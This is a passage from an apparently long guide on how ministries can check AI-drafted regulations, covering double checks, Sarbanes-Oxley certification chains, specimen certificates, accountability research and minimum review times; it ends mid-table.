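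The estimate is also unstable with lists this short. If the lists had eight errors in common instead of nine, it would rise from 16 to 18. Someone should remove false alarms from both lists before comparing them. The estimate can't account for omissions that neither reviewer would think of, because they don't affect the lists.

### Keeping the second check independent

The simplest precaution is to give the second reviewer a clean copy of the draft, without the first reviewer's comments, signature or anything else that shows who read it first. In several of the experiments, this information made second checkers less careful. A clean copy costs the department almost nothing, though the second reviewer may spend some time finding errors the first has already reported.

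Each reviewer should then give a third person a written list of queries before the two reviewers discuss the draft. If they talk first, one may drop a valid query because the other seems sure of the text, and nobody can calculate the overlap between their lists. Once both lists are in, the reviewers can meet to settle the queries that only one raised. They should check each of these against a source, because the other reviewer's silence isn't evidence that the query is wrong.

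A second reviewer helps more if their knowledge differs from the first reviewer's. In the example with easy and hard errors, suppose the first reviewer is a lawyer and the ten hard errors are about money. If the department adds another lawyer, the pair misses five errors. If it adds a finance official who finds 90% of the errors about money and 30% of the rest, the pair misses only 1.4 (0.1 × 0.7 × 20), even though the official, like the lawyer, finds just 12 errors alone.

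The overlap estimate then errs in the other direction and comes out too high. The lawyer and the finance official would share about 5.4 errors, so the formula would give a total of about 27, with eight still to find. An approver who wants a usable estimate needs two people looking for the same kinds of error in the same pages, although two people with different strengths would catch more errors.

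If time is short, the reviewers can divide the text. Suppose each has 25 hours, enough to look up 500 of the 1,000 checkable statements, and looking up a wrong statement reveals the error 90% of the time. If each takes a different half of the statements, they will find 18 of the 20 errors. If each picks 500 at random, they will check some statements twice and others not at all, and find about 14. Dividing the text may also reduce loafing, because each reviewer knows that nobody else will catch an error in her half.

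But each half then has only one reviewer. As a compromise, both reviewers could check the provisions where a mistake would do the most damage, such as penalties and new powers, and split the rest. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* similarly argues that, in hospitals, a few independent checks at the most vulnerable points will probably work much better than a great many everywhere. The shared provisions would also let the department measure how much the two reviewers' findings overlap.

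Adding a third or fourth reviewer may not help. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by Sagan in which each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. Real reviewers may loaf more or less, but the calculation is a reason to be wary of sending a draft to ten colleagues for comments.

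A small city may have only one other person available, and he may already have seen the first reviewer's comments. In that case, he will probably help more by looking up statements she had no time to check than by rechecking the ones she already checked.

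## Certifying the text through a chain of signatures

When several people have checked parts of a draft, the approver needs to know who checked what. The chief executive of a large company has a similar problem with its accounts, because hundreds of employees may have supplied the figures. In July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. The Act also introduced new controls and audits, and much of the debate about it is over which of these measures helped.

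### What executives certify

Section 302 of the Act, now part of the U.S. Code, requires both officers to certify every quarterly and annual report. Each of them states that:

- she has reviewed the report;
- as far as she knows, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact (one that would matter to an investor) and leaves out nothing whose absence would make it misleading;
- as far as she knows, the accounts fairly present the company's finances;
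- she and the other officer are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that colleagues pass important information up to them, and have evaluated them within the past 90 days;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls;
- the report discloses any significant changes to the controls since that evaluation.

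"As far as she knows" would be a large loophole, because a minister who has never opened a regulation can truthfully say that she knows of no errors in it. The Act narrows the loophole by making the officers responsible for a system that keeps them informed. Mondaq's *Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, can act against a company with inadequate disclosure controls even if nothing it disclosed was wrong.

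Section 906 requires a second certificate and adds criminal penalties. Under the U.S. Code, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if she does so wilfully. Under section 304, if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, both officers must repay any bonuses and profits from selling its shares that they received in the 12 months after the faulty accounts first appeared. American courts have ruled that this applies even if the misconduct was not their own.

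Under section 404, management must also assess the company's controls over its accounts every year. An outside auditor then reports on that assessment, although the U.S. Code exempts smaller companies from this audit.

### The signatures underneath

The law doesn't tell companies how to check a report before the officers sign it. In SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the regulator declined to prescribe a procedure and only recommended a committee to decide what the company must disclose. Many companies responded with sub-certification, in which subordinates sign statements that support the certificates of the people above them. A typical cascade works like this:

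1. The finance office sends each division head a form listing what she must confirm, with space for exceptions.
2. She collects similar forms from the managers and accountants who report to her.
3. Each person signs for his or her own part and writes down anything that is wrong, missing or uncertain.
4. The disclosure committee follows up the exceptions.
5. The chief executive and finance chief read the committee's findings and sign.

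The exceptions are the useful part, because a form that comes back signed and blank gives the committee nothing to follow up.

### What a signature does by itself

A month before the Act became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 large companies to swear that their companies' recent accounts were accurate. The new rules on controls and audits were not yet in force, so the order is the closest thing to a test of the signature's effect alone.

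Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies that had to respond by 14 August 2002. They found no significant share price reaction, whether or not a company's officers signed. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". More than 95% of the companies met the deadline, and the rest were bankrupt or had well-publicised accounting problems, so investors could have guessed nearly every result in advance.

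Other researchers did find a market reaction. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports that share prices rose more than expected, on average, when officers certified. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, estimated a gain of 0.85 to 1% for 40 banking companies. The rise on the day of signing was significant only for banks that signed at least five days early, perhaps because the first few signatures settled most of investors' doubts about the other banks. Banks that were harder for outsiders to judge gained more.

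Like the banks' investors, a minister who hasn't read a regulation is an outsider who finds it hard to judge, so a signature might reassure her as it seems to have reassured them. But these studies measured what investors believed, not whether the accounts became more accurate. The officers may have checked more carefully before swearing an oath, or they may have signed what they would have published anyway.

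The evidence on the audits comes closer to measuring accuracy. *Internal Controls* (2013), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared companies exempt from the section 404 audit with companies that had to have one. Between 2005 and 2011, a larger share of the exempt companies generally had to restate, or correct, accounts they had already published. Officers certified the reports in both groups, so their signatures can't explain the difference.

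Company size might explain the difference, since the exempt companies had less than $75 million in publicly held shares and may have had weaker accounting departments. The difference also looks modest. Exempt companies made up 62% of those that restated (2,834 of 4,536) and about 61% of all public companies in 2010. This comparison is rough because the first figure covers seven years and the second covers one. Restatements also cover only the errors that someone discovered, and a company without an audit may have more undiscovered errors.

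A rule the SEC proposed in May 2026 may allow a better test. It would extend the exemption to about 81% of reporting companies, which together have 6.5% of the market's publicly held share value, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. Mondaq's *The SEC’s Three-Part Proposal In Support Of Capital Formation* (2026) notes that managers would still have to assess their own controls. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form, partly because it would free most public companies from rules that Congress designed for them. If the SEC does adopt it, researchers could compare companies just above and just below the new $2 billion threshold. Because these companies would be nearly the same size, a difference in restatements would be better evidence of the audit's effect.

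### The Scrushy trial

HealthSouth, an Alabama-based chain of rehabilitation hospitals, overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Its founder, Richard Scrushy, became the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud and testified that he had known about it. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden it from him. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

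Four years later, in a shareholder lawsuit, a judge found that he had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Civil courts require less proof than criminal ones, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a signature and the testimony of five finance chiefs had not convinced a criminal jury that he knew the accounts were false.

Prosecutors have seldom used section 906 since. They have to prove that the officer knew the report was false, and if they can prove that, they can often charge her with securities fraud, which carries up to 25 years in prison. The small number of prosecutions is therefore weak evidence of how many officers have signed false certificates, or how many the threat has deterred.

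The Act's criminal penalties are aimed at people who lie, but the typical mistake in an AI-drafted regulation is one that nobody who signed it knew about, such as a fee copied from an old schedule. For a ministry, the more useful part of the Act is the duty to build a system for reporting problems to the person who signs.

### How a chain weakens

Suppose a ministry builds a chain of four signatures for the hypothetical 200-page regulation. An official checks part of the text against its sources. Her manager opens a few of those sources to see whether she did. A director checks whether the certificates together cover the whole draft, and the ministry's top official follows up on any gaps. Each does the job 80% of the time and otherwise signs without doing it.

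If four signers each do their jobs 80% of the time and their lapses are independent, all four do their jobs only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), but the minister sees four signatures every time.

| Signatures in the chain | All checks real, if each is real 80% of the time | All checks real, if each is real 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 64% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 86% |
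| 4 | 41% | 81% |
| 6 | 26% | 74% |

Lapses probably aren't independent. All four checks could actually be done as often as 80% of the time if everyone skips them in the same rushed week before a deadline, but only 20% of the time if their lapses never coincide.

Skipping some checks also does more harm than skipping others. Only the first official looks closely at the wording, so if she skips her check, the three people above her are signing for a review that never happened. If she does her check but the director skips his, most of the benefit remains. A ministry should therefore keep the chain short and put most of its effort into the first check.

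### Specimen certificates

A certificate, like a checklist, is more informative if it is hard to complete without doing the work. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a check took place, and 95% of people who skip a check sign a plain form anyway. A signature then raises that chance to only 81%. If the form instead asks for details that only 30% of those people would invent, a completed form raises the chance to 93%. For a draft with four signed checks, the chance that all four took place rises from 43% with plain forms to 75% with detailed ones.

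With the stricter form, about 45% of drafts would arrive missing at least one certificate, compared with 4% for the plain form. That would be a nuisance, but someone could do the missing checks before the minister signs. The 30% is a guess, and it could be too low now that a chatbot can produce plausible page references in seconds.

Here is a specimen for Joan Baird, the finance official in the sample checklist:

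> **Certificate for part of the draft water pipe regulation, version 7**
>
> I checked the 120 fees, penalties and other sums of money on pages 31 to 80. I did not check anything else.
>
> I looked up 105 of these sums myself, 80 in the ministry's fee schedule of April 2026 and 25 in the cost study of May 2026. This took me 5 hours and 15 minutes on 2 and 3 September. The attached list gives the page I opened for each one.
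>
> Four sums were wrong. Version 7 contains my corrections.
>
> I could not check the other 15 sums, on pages 76 to 80, because they come from a survey of suppliers that is not finished.
>
> I found no record of anyone choosing the penalty for late inspections on page 62.
>
> This certificate lapses if anyone changes pages 31 to 80.
>
> Joan Baird, finance office, 4 September 2026

The lapsing clause matters more with AI drafting because an official can ask a chatbot to "tidy up" a chapter the evening before signing and get back 20 rewritten pages, each of which may contain a new mistake. Comparison software can show whether the certified pages have changed.

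The director's certificate should describe only what he did himself:

> I received four certificates, which cover 860 of the 1,000 checkable statements in version 7. I opened the sources for three entries from each certificate, and the sources supported the text in all 12 cases. Nobody has checked the other 140 statements, which I list below. I have not read the whole draft.

The minister can now decide whether to have the remaining 140 statements looked up, a choice she would not have known she had from a bare signature. The work would take about seven hours. If 2% of the statements are wrong, she can expect it to remove up to three errors. She may decide to sign without it, but she will know that those statements have not been looked up.

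The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) asks for much less. It requires a responsible person to confirm that AI output is factually correct, appropriate for use and something she will stand behind. Before releasing the text, she should be comfortable saying, "If this is wrong, it's on me." Sending the document or signing it off in the ordinary way is often enough to document the review, and agencies keep a log of reviews only if they consider it appropriate.

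That is reasonable for an internal email, because filling in a detailed certificate could take longer than writing the message. Oregon also tells agencies to specify in advance what a reviewer must check, including names, dates, amounts and citations, and requires more detailed safeguards for higher-risk uses. But an ordinary sign-off shows only who accepted responsibility, not whether she opened the fee schedule.

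### Paperwork, blame and false comfort

Companies complained about the cost of the section 404 audits from the start. GAO found that the costs could be significant, especially for smaller companies, but had fallen since 2004, and that it was difficult to measure whether the benefits outweighed them. A sub-certificate takes much less work than an audit. Baird has to note the page for each sum anyway to keep track of her work, so the certificate might add ten minutes to her five hours of checking. The work becomes excessive when a ministry demands a certificate for every document. The ministry could limit them to texts that impose charges, create penalties or give someone new powers. In a city like Kingsland, half a page from the water superintendent on the fees in the backflow ordinance would have been enough.

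A more serious complaint is that the cascade pushes blame downwards. The chief executive collects signatures from people who depend on her for their jobs, and if something goes wrong, she can produce the forms and say the signers misled her. A junior official who wants more time may feel she has to sign. Being allowed to write "not checked" protects her only if her superiors don't punish her for it.

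Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, returns responsibility to senior managers. A bank must give its regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for, and a map showing how those responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise her personally, provided they show that she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken. She can delegate the work, but she must choose suitable people and supervise them.

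In 2023 one of these regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. The bank had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them could not get into their accounts. The regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly supervised the supplier running the system. Unlike the prosecutors in the Scrushy trial, the regulator didn't have to prove that he knew the system would fail.

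That standard suits AI-drafted text better than section 906 does, because it covers carelessness as well as lying. A ministry could adopt part of it by naming one senior official for each regulation and asking her, after any serious error, what she did to test the certificates her subordinates signed. The standard would be harder to apply to the minister, who answers to parliament and the voters rather than to a regulator. Regulators have imposed few fines on senior managers. That may be because managers have become more careful or because cases are hard to prove, so the record doesn't show how many mistakes the regime prevents.

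Certificates can also make the approver less careful, even though they can't show how many errors the signers missed. In the experiments on second checkers, some people put in less effort when a colleague they considered reliable had checked first, and a page of signatures may well have the same effect on a minister. Putting the unchecked passages at the top of the page should help, because it gives her something to decide before she reaches the signatures.

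## Making reviewers answerable and fixing the tests in advance

A certificate records who checked which pages, but not how carefully. Reviewers may check more carefully if they know they will have to explain what they did. Psychologists call this accountability and have tested it on many kinds of judgement, including a few made with automated help. The minister can also use pre-commitment, which means writing down her standards before the draft arrives and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI system's.

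### When having to explain helps

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, when it does nothing and when it makes matters worse. According to Lerner and Tetlock, people think most carefully when they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it, when they must justify how they reached it and not only the result, and when they don't know what their audience wants to hear.

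Timing matters because people defend opinions they already hold. A reviewer who approves a draft on Monday and learns on Friday that she must justify the approval will look for arguments in its favour. Tetlock and Mellers's *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* cites studies in which accountability made people more defensive and more committed to a failing course of action. Having to justify the method matters because the reviewer can't explain how she checked a fee unless she checked it. If she knows what her audience thinks, she can just agree with it, which takes less effort than working out what is true.

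Suppose a deputy reviews the invented water pipe regulation, and the whole ministry knows that the minister favours it. He probably helped to commission it, so he had formed an opinion before anyone told him he would have to explain it. The minister will ask him whether the draft is ready, not how he checked it, and he knows which answer she hopes for. He is accountable to her, but none of the three conditions holds.

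*Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment that comes close to his position, in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Few ministers can hide their views, especially on a policy they have announced in parliament. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, similarly notes that people who answer to managers or voters usually know their opinions. But the minister can have the deputy explain his review to someone else, such as an official from another ministry with no stake in water pipes.

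### Accountability in a simulated cockpit

The most relevant experiments use a simulated flight. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes one version. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges never were.

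The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the gauges or the map. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84, so taking it away would have done more harm than good.

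Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability could reduce such mistakes. Cummings (2006) reports in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that participants who had to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights missed fewer unannounced events, followed fewer wrong instructions and performed better overall. Accountability reduced automation bias only when participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, rather than for other parts of the task. A ministry that makes reviewers answer mainly for meeting a deadline therefore shouldn't expect them to find more errors.

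Professionals may respond less than students do. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar test with professional pilots and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but the feeling may not have caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Pilots also answer for their passengers' lives every day, so an experimenter's questions may not have added much, and a ministry lawyer may be equally used to scrutiny.

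Two smaller studies are a little more encouraging. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors unless they were held accountable. Wilkins told half of his 40 participants that he would interview them after a computer game and told the rest that he was not collecting data. The two groups played differently even though no authority figure was in the room, so a minister may not need to be present while her reviewers work.

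Checking the aid in the cockpit took a glance at an instrument that was always right, but checking a statement in a regulation can take three minutes with a fee schedule that may be out of date. A reviewer who has to answer for 1,000 statements but has time to look up only 100 may just become anxious, or query whatever looks odd.

There seem to be no experiments comparing reviewers of AI-drafted text who are held accountable with reviewers who are not. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that research on relying too heavily on AI has mostly used multiple-choice decisions with a right answer. The closest recent evidence is *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), in which 15 researchers thought aloud as they worked with AI tools. They still felt responsible for the output, however confident the AI sounded, and ten valued AI for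 supporting tasks that did not directly shape their scholarly judgement. All 15 had reputations to protect and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether having a reputation at stake made them catch more mistakes.

### Answering for the method or for the result

A ministry can hold a reviewer accountable for how she checked the text (process accountability) or for how many errors came to light after it was signed (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews laboratory research that favours process accountability, but also points out blind spots in that research.

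Under process accountability, a reviewer can put her effort into looking thorough. Tetlock and Mellers warn that such systems can turn into rituals that mainly deflect critics' questions. People can manipulate outcome measures too. When the food company Heinz paid managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, some shifted the timing of shipments to produce a steady rise. A reviewer judged on errors found after a document is signed might argue that a wrong fee was "almost right".

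Holding people accountable for outcomes has worked well where they get regular feedback. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than people held accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Those held accountable for their methods shared more useful knowledge with others.

Forecasters soon learn whether they were right, but reviewers of regulations seldom do. Tetlock and Mellers use a simple formula from economics:

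y = a + e

When the value of someone's work depends heavily on things outside her control, we can infer little about her effort from it. Suppose each missed error has a 10% chance of coming to light within a year. A reviewer who misses eight errors has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that none of them surfaces, compared with 66% (0.9⁴) for a better reviewer who misses only four. A year in which no missed errors surface is therefore weak evidence that a review was careful.

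Either kind of pressure may also change only how readily a reviewer raises queries, as the warning did in the invented example. Tetlock and Mellers make this point about analysts who look for secret nuclear weapons programmes. Unless accountability improves the analysts' information or how they use it, it can only exchange missed programmes for false alarms, or the reverse. Without such an improvement, the invented reviewer's d′ stays the same, and she will query everything if she expects blame only for missed errors.

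Combining early and later checks on the reviewer seems best for a ministry. Soon after the review, someone asks her which sources she opened, what evidence against the draft she looked for and why she dismissed any she found. When an error comes to light later, the ministry asks whether a reasonable check would have found it. It counts both the errors she missed and the queries she raised without good reason.

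### Signing at the top of the form

An easier step is to have people sign a declaration before they start work, so that honesty is on their minds. In 2012 Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that this worked. In one of their studies, a car insurer's customers stated how far they had driven. According to Collins in *A default of disbelief*, customers who signed at the top of the form reported about 2,428 more miles per car, or 10.25% more, than those who signed at the bottom. Because insurers tend to charge more for higher mileage, the researchers took this as a sign of honesty. Various government agencies moved their signature boxes to the top.

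Five of the original researchers later helped to test the idea again. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) found no effect in five experiments with a total of 4,559 people, or in a large-sample repeat of one of the original laboratory studies. The journal's retraction notice of 13 September 2021, linked in *Living #100* (Mazar, 2023), followed evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data.

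Other laboratory studies do find that people cheat less after promising to be honest. But a promise would not have helped much even if the 2012 result had held up, because a reviewer who overlooks eight errors isn't lying when she signs. Moving Joan Baird's signature to the top of her certificate would not make her open the fee schedule, but the list of pages she opened gives her a reason to.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

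Pre-commitment tackles a different problem, which is that an AI system's answer can change what a reviewer thinks before she has thought it through. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes radiologists using AI to look for cancer. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from around 80% to about 22% among those with little or moderate experience, and even among the very experienced it fell from nearly 80% to 45%.

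A radiologist who writes down her own reading first has something to compare with the AI's. Choosing first also helped people in the carbohydrate experiment. Spatola (2026) adds a reason to keep up the habit. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, he reports that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then failed to notice even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece about his own research, so it gives reason for concern but doesn't measure the risk in a ministry.

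A reviewer who judges a draft before seeing an AI's advice may reject good advice along with bad, because she has already committed herself to an answer. Suppose an AI critic answers 100 questions about a draft. If the reviewer sees its answers straight away, she accepts 96% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. If she records her own answers first, she accepts 88% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Whenever she rejects a wrong answer, she finds the right one.

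| Right answers from the AI (of 100) | Reviewer's right answers if she sees the AI's first | Reviewer's right answers if she judges first |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 89 | 86 |
| 80 | 83 | 84 |
| 60 | 70 | 81 |

Judging first is better only if the share of right answers from the AI is below:

b / (b + g)

Here b is the extra share of bad advice she rejects (0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40), and g is the extra share of good advice she rejects (0.96 − 0.88 = 0.08). The break-even point is 83%. These rates are invented, but they show why judging first can lower accuracy when the AI is very reliable.

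The loss disappears if she looks up each disagreement instead of trusting her own answer. When the AI gets 90 answers right, judging first gives her about 11 more disagreements to look up, which takes 34 minutes, and she rejects four more wrong answers. If she needs a minute to write down each of her own answers, the whole exercise takes about two and a quarter hours. That is too long to spend on every statement in a regulation, but she could do it for the ten or so choices that matter most.

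How well this would work on a long text is uncertain. According to *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), researchers have tested most remedies for overreliance, including deciding before seeing the AI's answer, on choices between right and wrong answers and less often on writing. A reviewer also can't guess a fee before she has seen the schedule, but she can say in advance how often old pipes need inspecting.

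### Tests for the water pipe regulation

The minister has a similar problem, because a polished draft can lower her standards without her noticing. If it presents weak evidence for yearly inspections in confident prose, she may decide that weak evidence is enough. Before she sees the draft, she can guard against this by writing down what it must contain and what would make her reject it. The experiments on judging first tested people giving answers, not leaders setting standards, so this advice rests mainly on common sense.

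Here is a specimen, with a note from Helen Moss, the water engineer in the sample checklist:

> **Tests for the draft water pipe regulation, written on 8 June 2026, before drafting began**
>
> The draft must state:
>
> - who inspects the pipes, how often, and who pays;
> - what a supplier can do if it cannot afford an inspection;
> - how a supplier can appeal against a penalty;
> - who chose each fee and penalty, and why.
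>
> I will send it back if:
>
> - the evidence for yearly inspections comes only from large towns;
> - nobody has compared yearly inspections with two-yearly ones;
> - any new power has no basis in existing law;
> - it could force a rural supplier to close and offers no remedy.
>
> If I change a test, I will record the old version, the new one and my reason.
>
> *The minister*
>
> **Reviewer's judgement, written before reading the draft or any AI system's comments**
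>
> I would inspect pipes over 40 years old every year and the rest every two years. I am fairly sure about the old pipes and unsure about the rest. Failure records from small rural networks would change my mind.
>
> *Helen Moss, 10 June 2026*

The draft fails two of these tests, because its evidence comes from a one-year pilot in nine large towns and doesn't compare inspecting every year with inspecting every two years. The minister may still want to go ahead, perhaps because contamination is an urgent danger. If she does, she has to write down why she is accepting weaker evidence than she asked for in June. Without the written tests, she might not have noticed that she had lowered her standard.

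The tests can also be wrong. The minister may not know enough in June to ask the right questions, so she should consult someone like Moss before she settles the tests, and be willing to change one if she learns something from the draft. The record will also show whether several tests changed in the week before signature and whether each change let the draft pass.

The drafters need the list of required contents, but an AI system that receives it may write a neat paragraph for each item without any evidence to support it. The grounds for rejection are harder to avoid through wording alone, since rewriting a report can't make a pilot in nine large towns a rural one.

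Moss can compare her note with the draft. If she ends up agreeing with yearly inspections for all pipes, she should write down what persuaded her. A page of failure records is a good reason, but "the draft makes a strong case" suggests that she was swayed by the writing.

The minister's office can also make the reviewer accountable by telling her in June that an engineer from another ministry will question her after the review. He will ask how she checked several provisions, but he won't tell her beforehand which ones or what he thinks of the policy. A small city could ask an engineer from a neighbouring city to spend an hour doing the same.

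## Setting a minimum time between text and approval

An engineer from another ministry can ask a reviewer how she checked a draft, but if she had one afternoon for 200 pages, he will only learn that she checked very little. A minister can protect time for review with a rule. People often confuse three kinds:

- A reading-time rule sets aside working hours for a particular person to check the text.
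- A waiting period stops anyone approving the text until a set time has passed.
- A publication rule makes the final wording public for a set time before approval.

A ministry can follow one of these rules and get none of the benefits of the others. For example, it could hold the invented water pipe regulation for a week while nobody opens it, or give a lawyer 20 hours to review a version that someone rewrites the next day.

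### Two 72-hour rules

California legislators could once replace every word of a bill at the last minute, even with text on a different subject. Because of this practice, called "gut and amend", many of them could not read the final bill before voting, according to the League of Women Voters of California's *Proposition 54* (2016). The *California Constitution* requires each house to read a bill by title on three days, which delays the vote, but members can still change the wording between readings.

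Under Proposition 54, which went to the voters in November 2016, the legislature must now print each bill, distribute it to members and put it online in its final form at least 72 hours before the vote. The Legislative Analyst's Office told voters in *Proposition 54* (2016) that this also covered changes to a bill, so a late amendment restarts the 72 hours. According to Micheli (2024), in *Can Proposition 54 and the 72-house in Print Rule Be Waived?*, a house can skip the wait only if the governor states in writing that doing so is necessary to deal with a declared emergency, and two thirds of the house then agree in a separate recorded vote.

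The US House of Representatives also has a 72-hour rule, but members can waive it more easily. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives (The "72-Hour Rule")* (2025) explains how a simple majority can pass a bill on the day its text appears. Members first adopt a resolution that lets them take up a second resolution the same day. The second waives the 72 hours, and then they vote on the bill. Opponents sometimes call these "martial law" rules.

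Resolutions of this kind normally have to wait one "legislative day", which ends whenever the House adjourns. In June 2016 a committee presented one at 1:23 a.m., for a vote on a spending agreement. The House adjourned at 1:34, which ended the legislative day. It met again at 2:30 and took up the resolution at 2:33, 70 minutes after the committee had presented it.

The House rule also has a gap that California's wording closes. The resolution that sets the terms of debate can automatically insert an amendment into the bill without restarting the 72 hours. The majority party has promised to wait until the third calendar day before starting on a bill with a major amendment of this kind, but the day the amendment appears counts as the first. The House can therefore start on Wednesday morning if the amendment is posted on Monday night. The promise is also a party protocol rather than a rule of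 the House.

A minister who sets her own waiting period can waive it whenever it becomes inconvenient, much as the House majority can. She could copy California and require a written reason for each waiver, along with the agreement of someone who doesn't need the text approved that week.

### What happens when examiners get less time

Neither 72-hour rule sets aside working hours for reading, but the US Patent Office does, and its records are the best evidence that those hours matter. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, note that an application may take several years to reach a final decision, although an examiner spends an average of only 19 hours on it.

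The hours depend on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts them by roughly 10 to 15%, presumably because the Office expects experienced staff to work faster. For an application about artificial intelligence, an examiner on the lowest grade in the study gets 45.1 hours and one on the highest gets 23.4.

Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions to separate the effect of time from other influences. Across more than a million applications, they compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so the results can't simply reflect lenient examiners being promoted more often. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners don't get better ones. Examiners also reach each grade after different lengths of service, which let the researchers account for experience.

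As the time per application fell by about half, the share of applications that examiners granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions and were less likely to object that an invention was obvious, an objection that takes a long time to prepare. The European and Japanese offices, which spend more on each application, were also less likely to grant patents for the inventions these examiners approved. Many of the extra patents were therefore probably mistakes.

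Promotion also changes other things, such as letting examiners on the top grades approve applications without a colleague's signature. But grant rates also rose at the lower promotions, where the signature requirement didn't change. A later study, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), adds a test that doesn't depend on promotions. In 2010 the Office gave every examiner two more hours per application, and signs of validity improved for "secondary" drug patents, which cover features such as how a patient takes the drug.

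In the same study, a promotion that cut examination time lowered, by about ten percentage points, the share of secondary patents that the European office also allowed. The researchers found no such effect for patents on active ingredients, which are easier to check. Extra time may likewise help a ministry's reviewer more with checking the evidence for yearly inspections than with checking the spelling of a supplier's name.

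The patent findings should carry over fairly well to ministry lawyers. By law, an examiner must grant a patent unless she can explain what is wrong with it, so a shortage of time leads to approvals. A ministry lawyer who runs out of time usually has no objection to put forward either, and the draft goes ahead. But the study varied working hours, so it gives no reason to expect better review from three extra days if the lawyer spends them on other work.

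### Slower reading and slower advice

In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) found that review speed affected the share of defects software developers removed from their own work, even after accounting for ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviews found nearly two thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. Careful people may choose to read slowly, so this is weaker evidence than the patent study.

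A developer reviewing code at 200 lines an hour spends 18 seconds on each line. Someone reading prose at 238 words a minute covers a 12-word line in about three seconds. At the developer's pace, the 90,000-word regulation would take 37.5 hours instead of 6.3. Code is denser than prose, so a ministry needn't adopt that pace, but 6.3 hours is probably only enough to find out what the regulation says.

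Giving a reviewer more text at once may also make the review less thorough. CMCrossroads recommends reviewing about 200 lines of code at a time and never more than 400, because reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger batches. Cleaner code in the larger batches could explain part of that difference, since the measure counts only the defects reviewers found.

Experiments on AI advice have tested much shorter delays. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course while they could see an AI system's prediction. When the AI was wrong on questions they should have been able to answer, they disagreed with it 48% of the time with 10 seconds to decide and 67% of the time with 25.

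A second experiment, with 479 people, had less encouraging results. The figures below are for questions the AI answered wrongly and with low confidence.

| What people had | Right answers |
|---|---|
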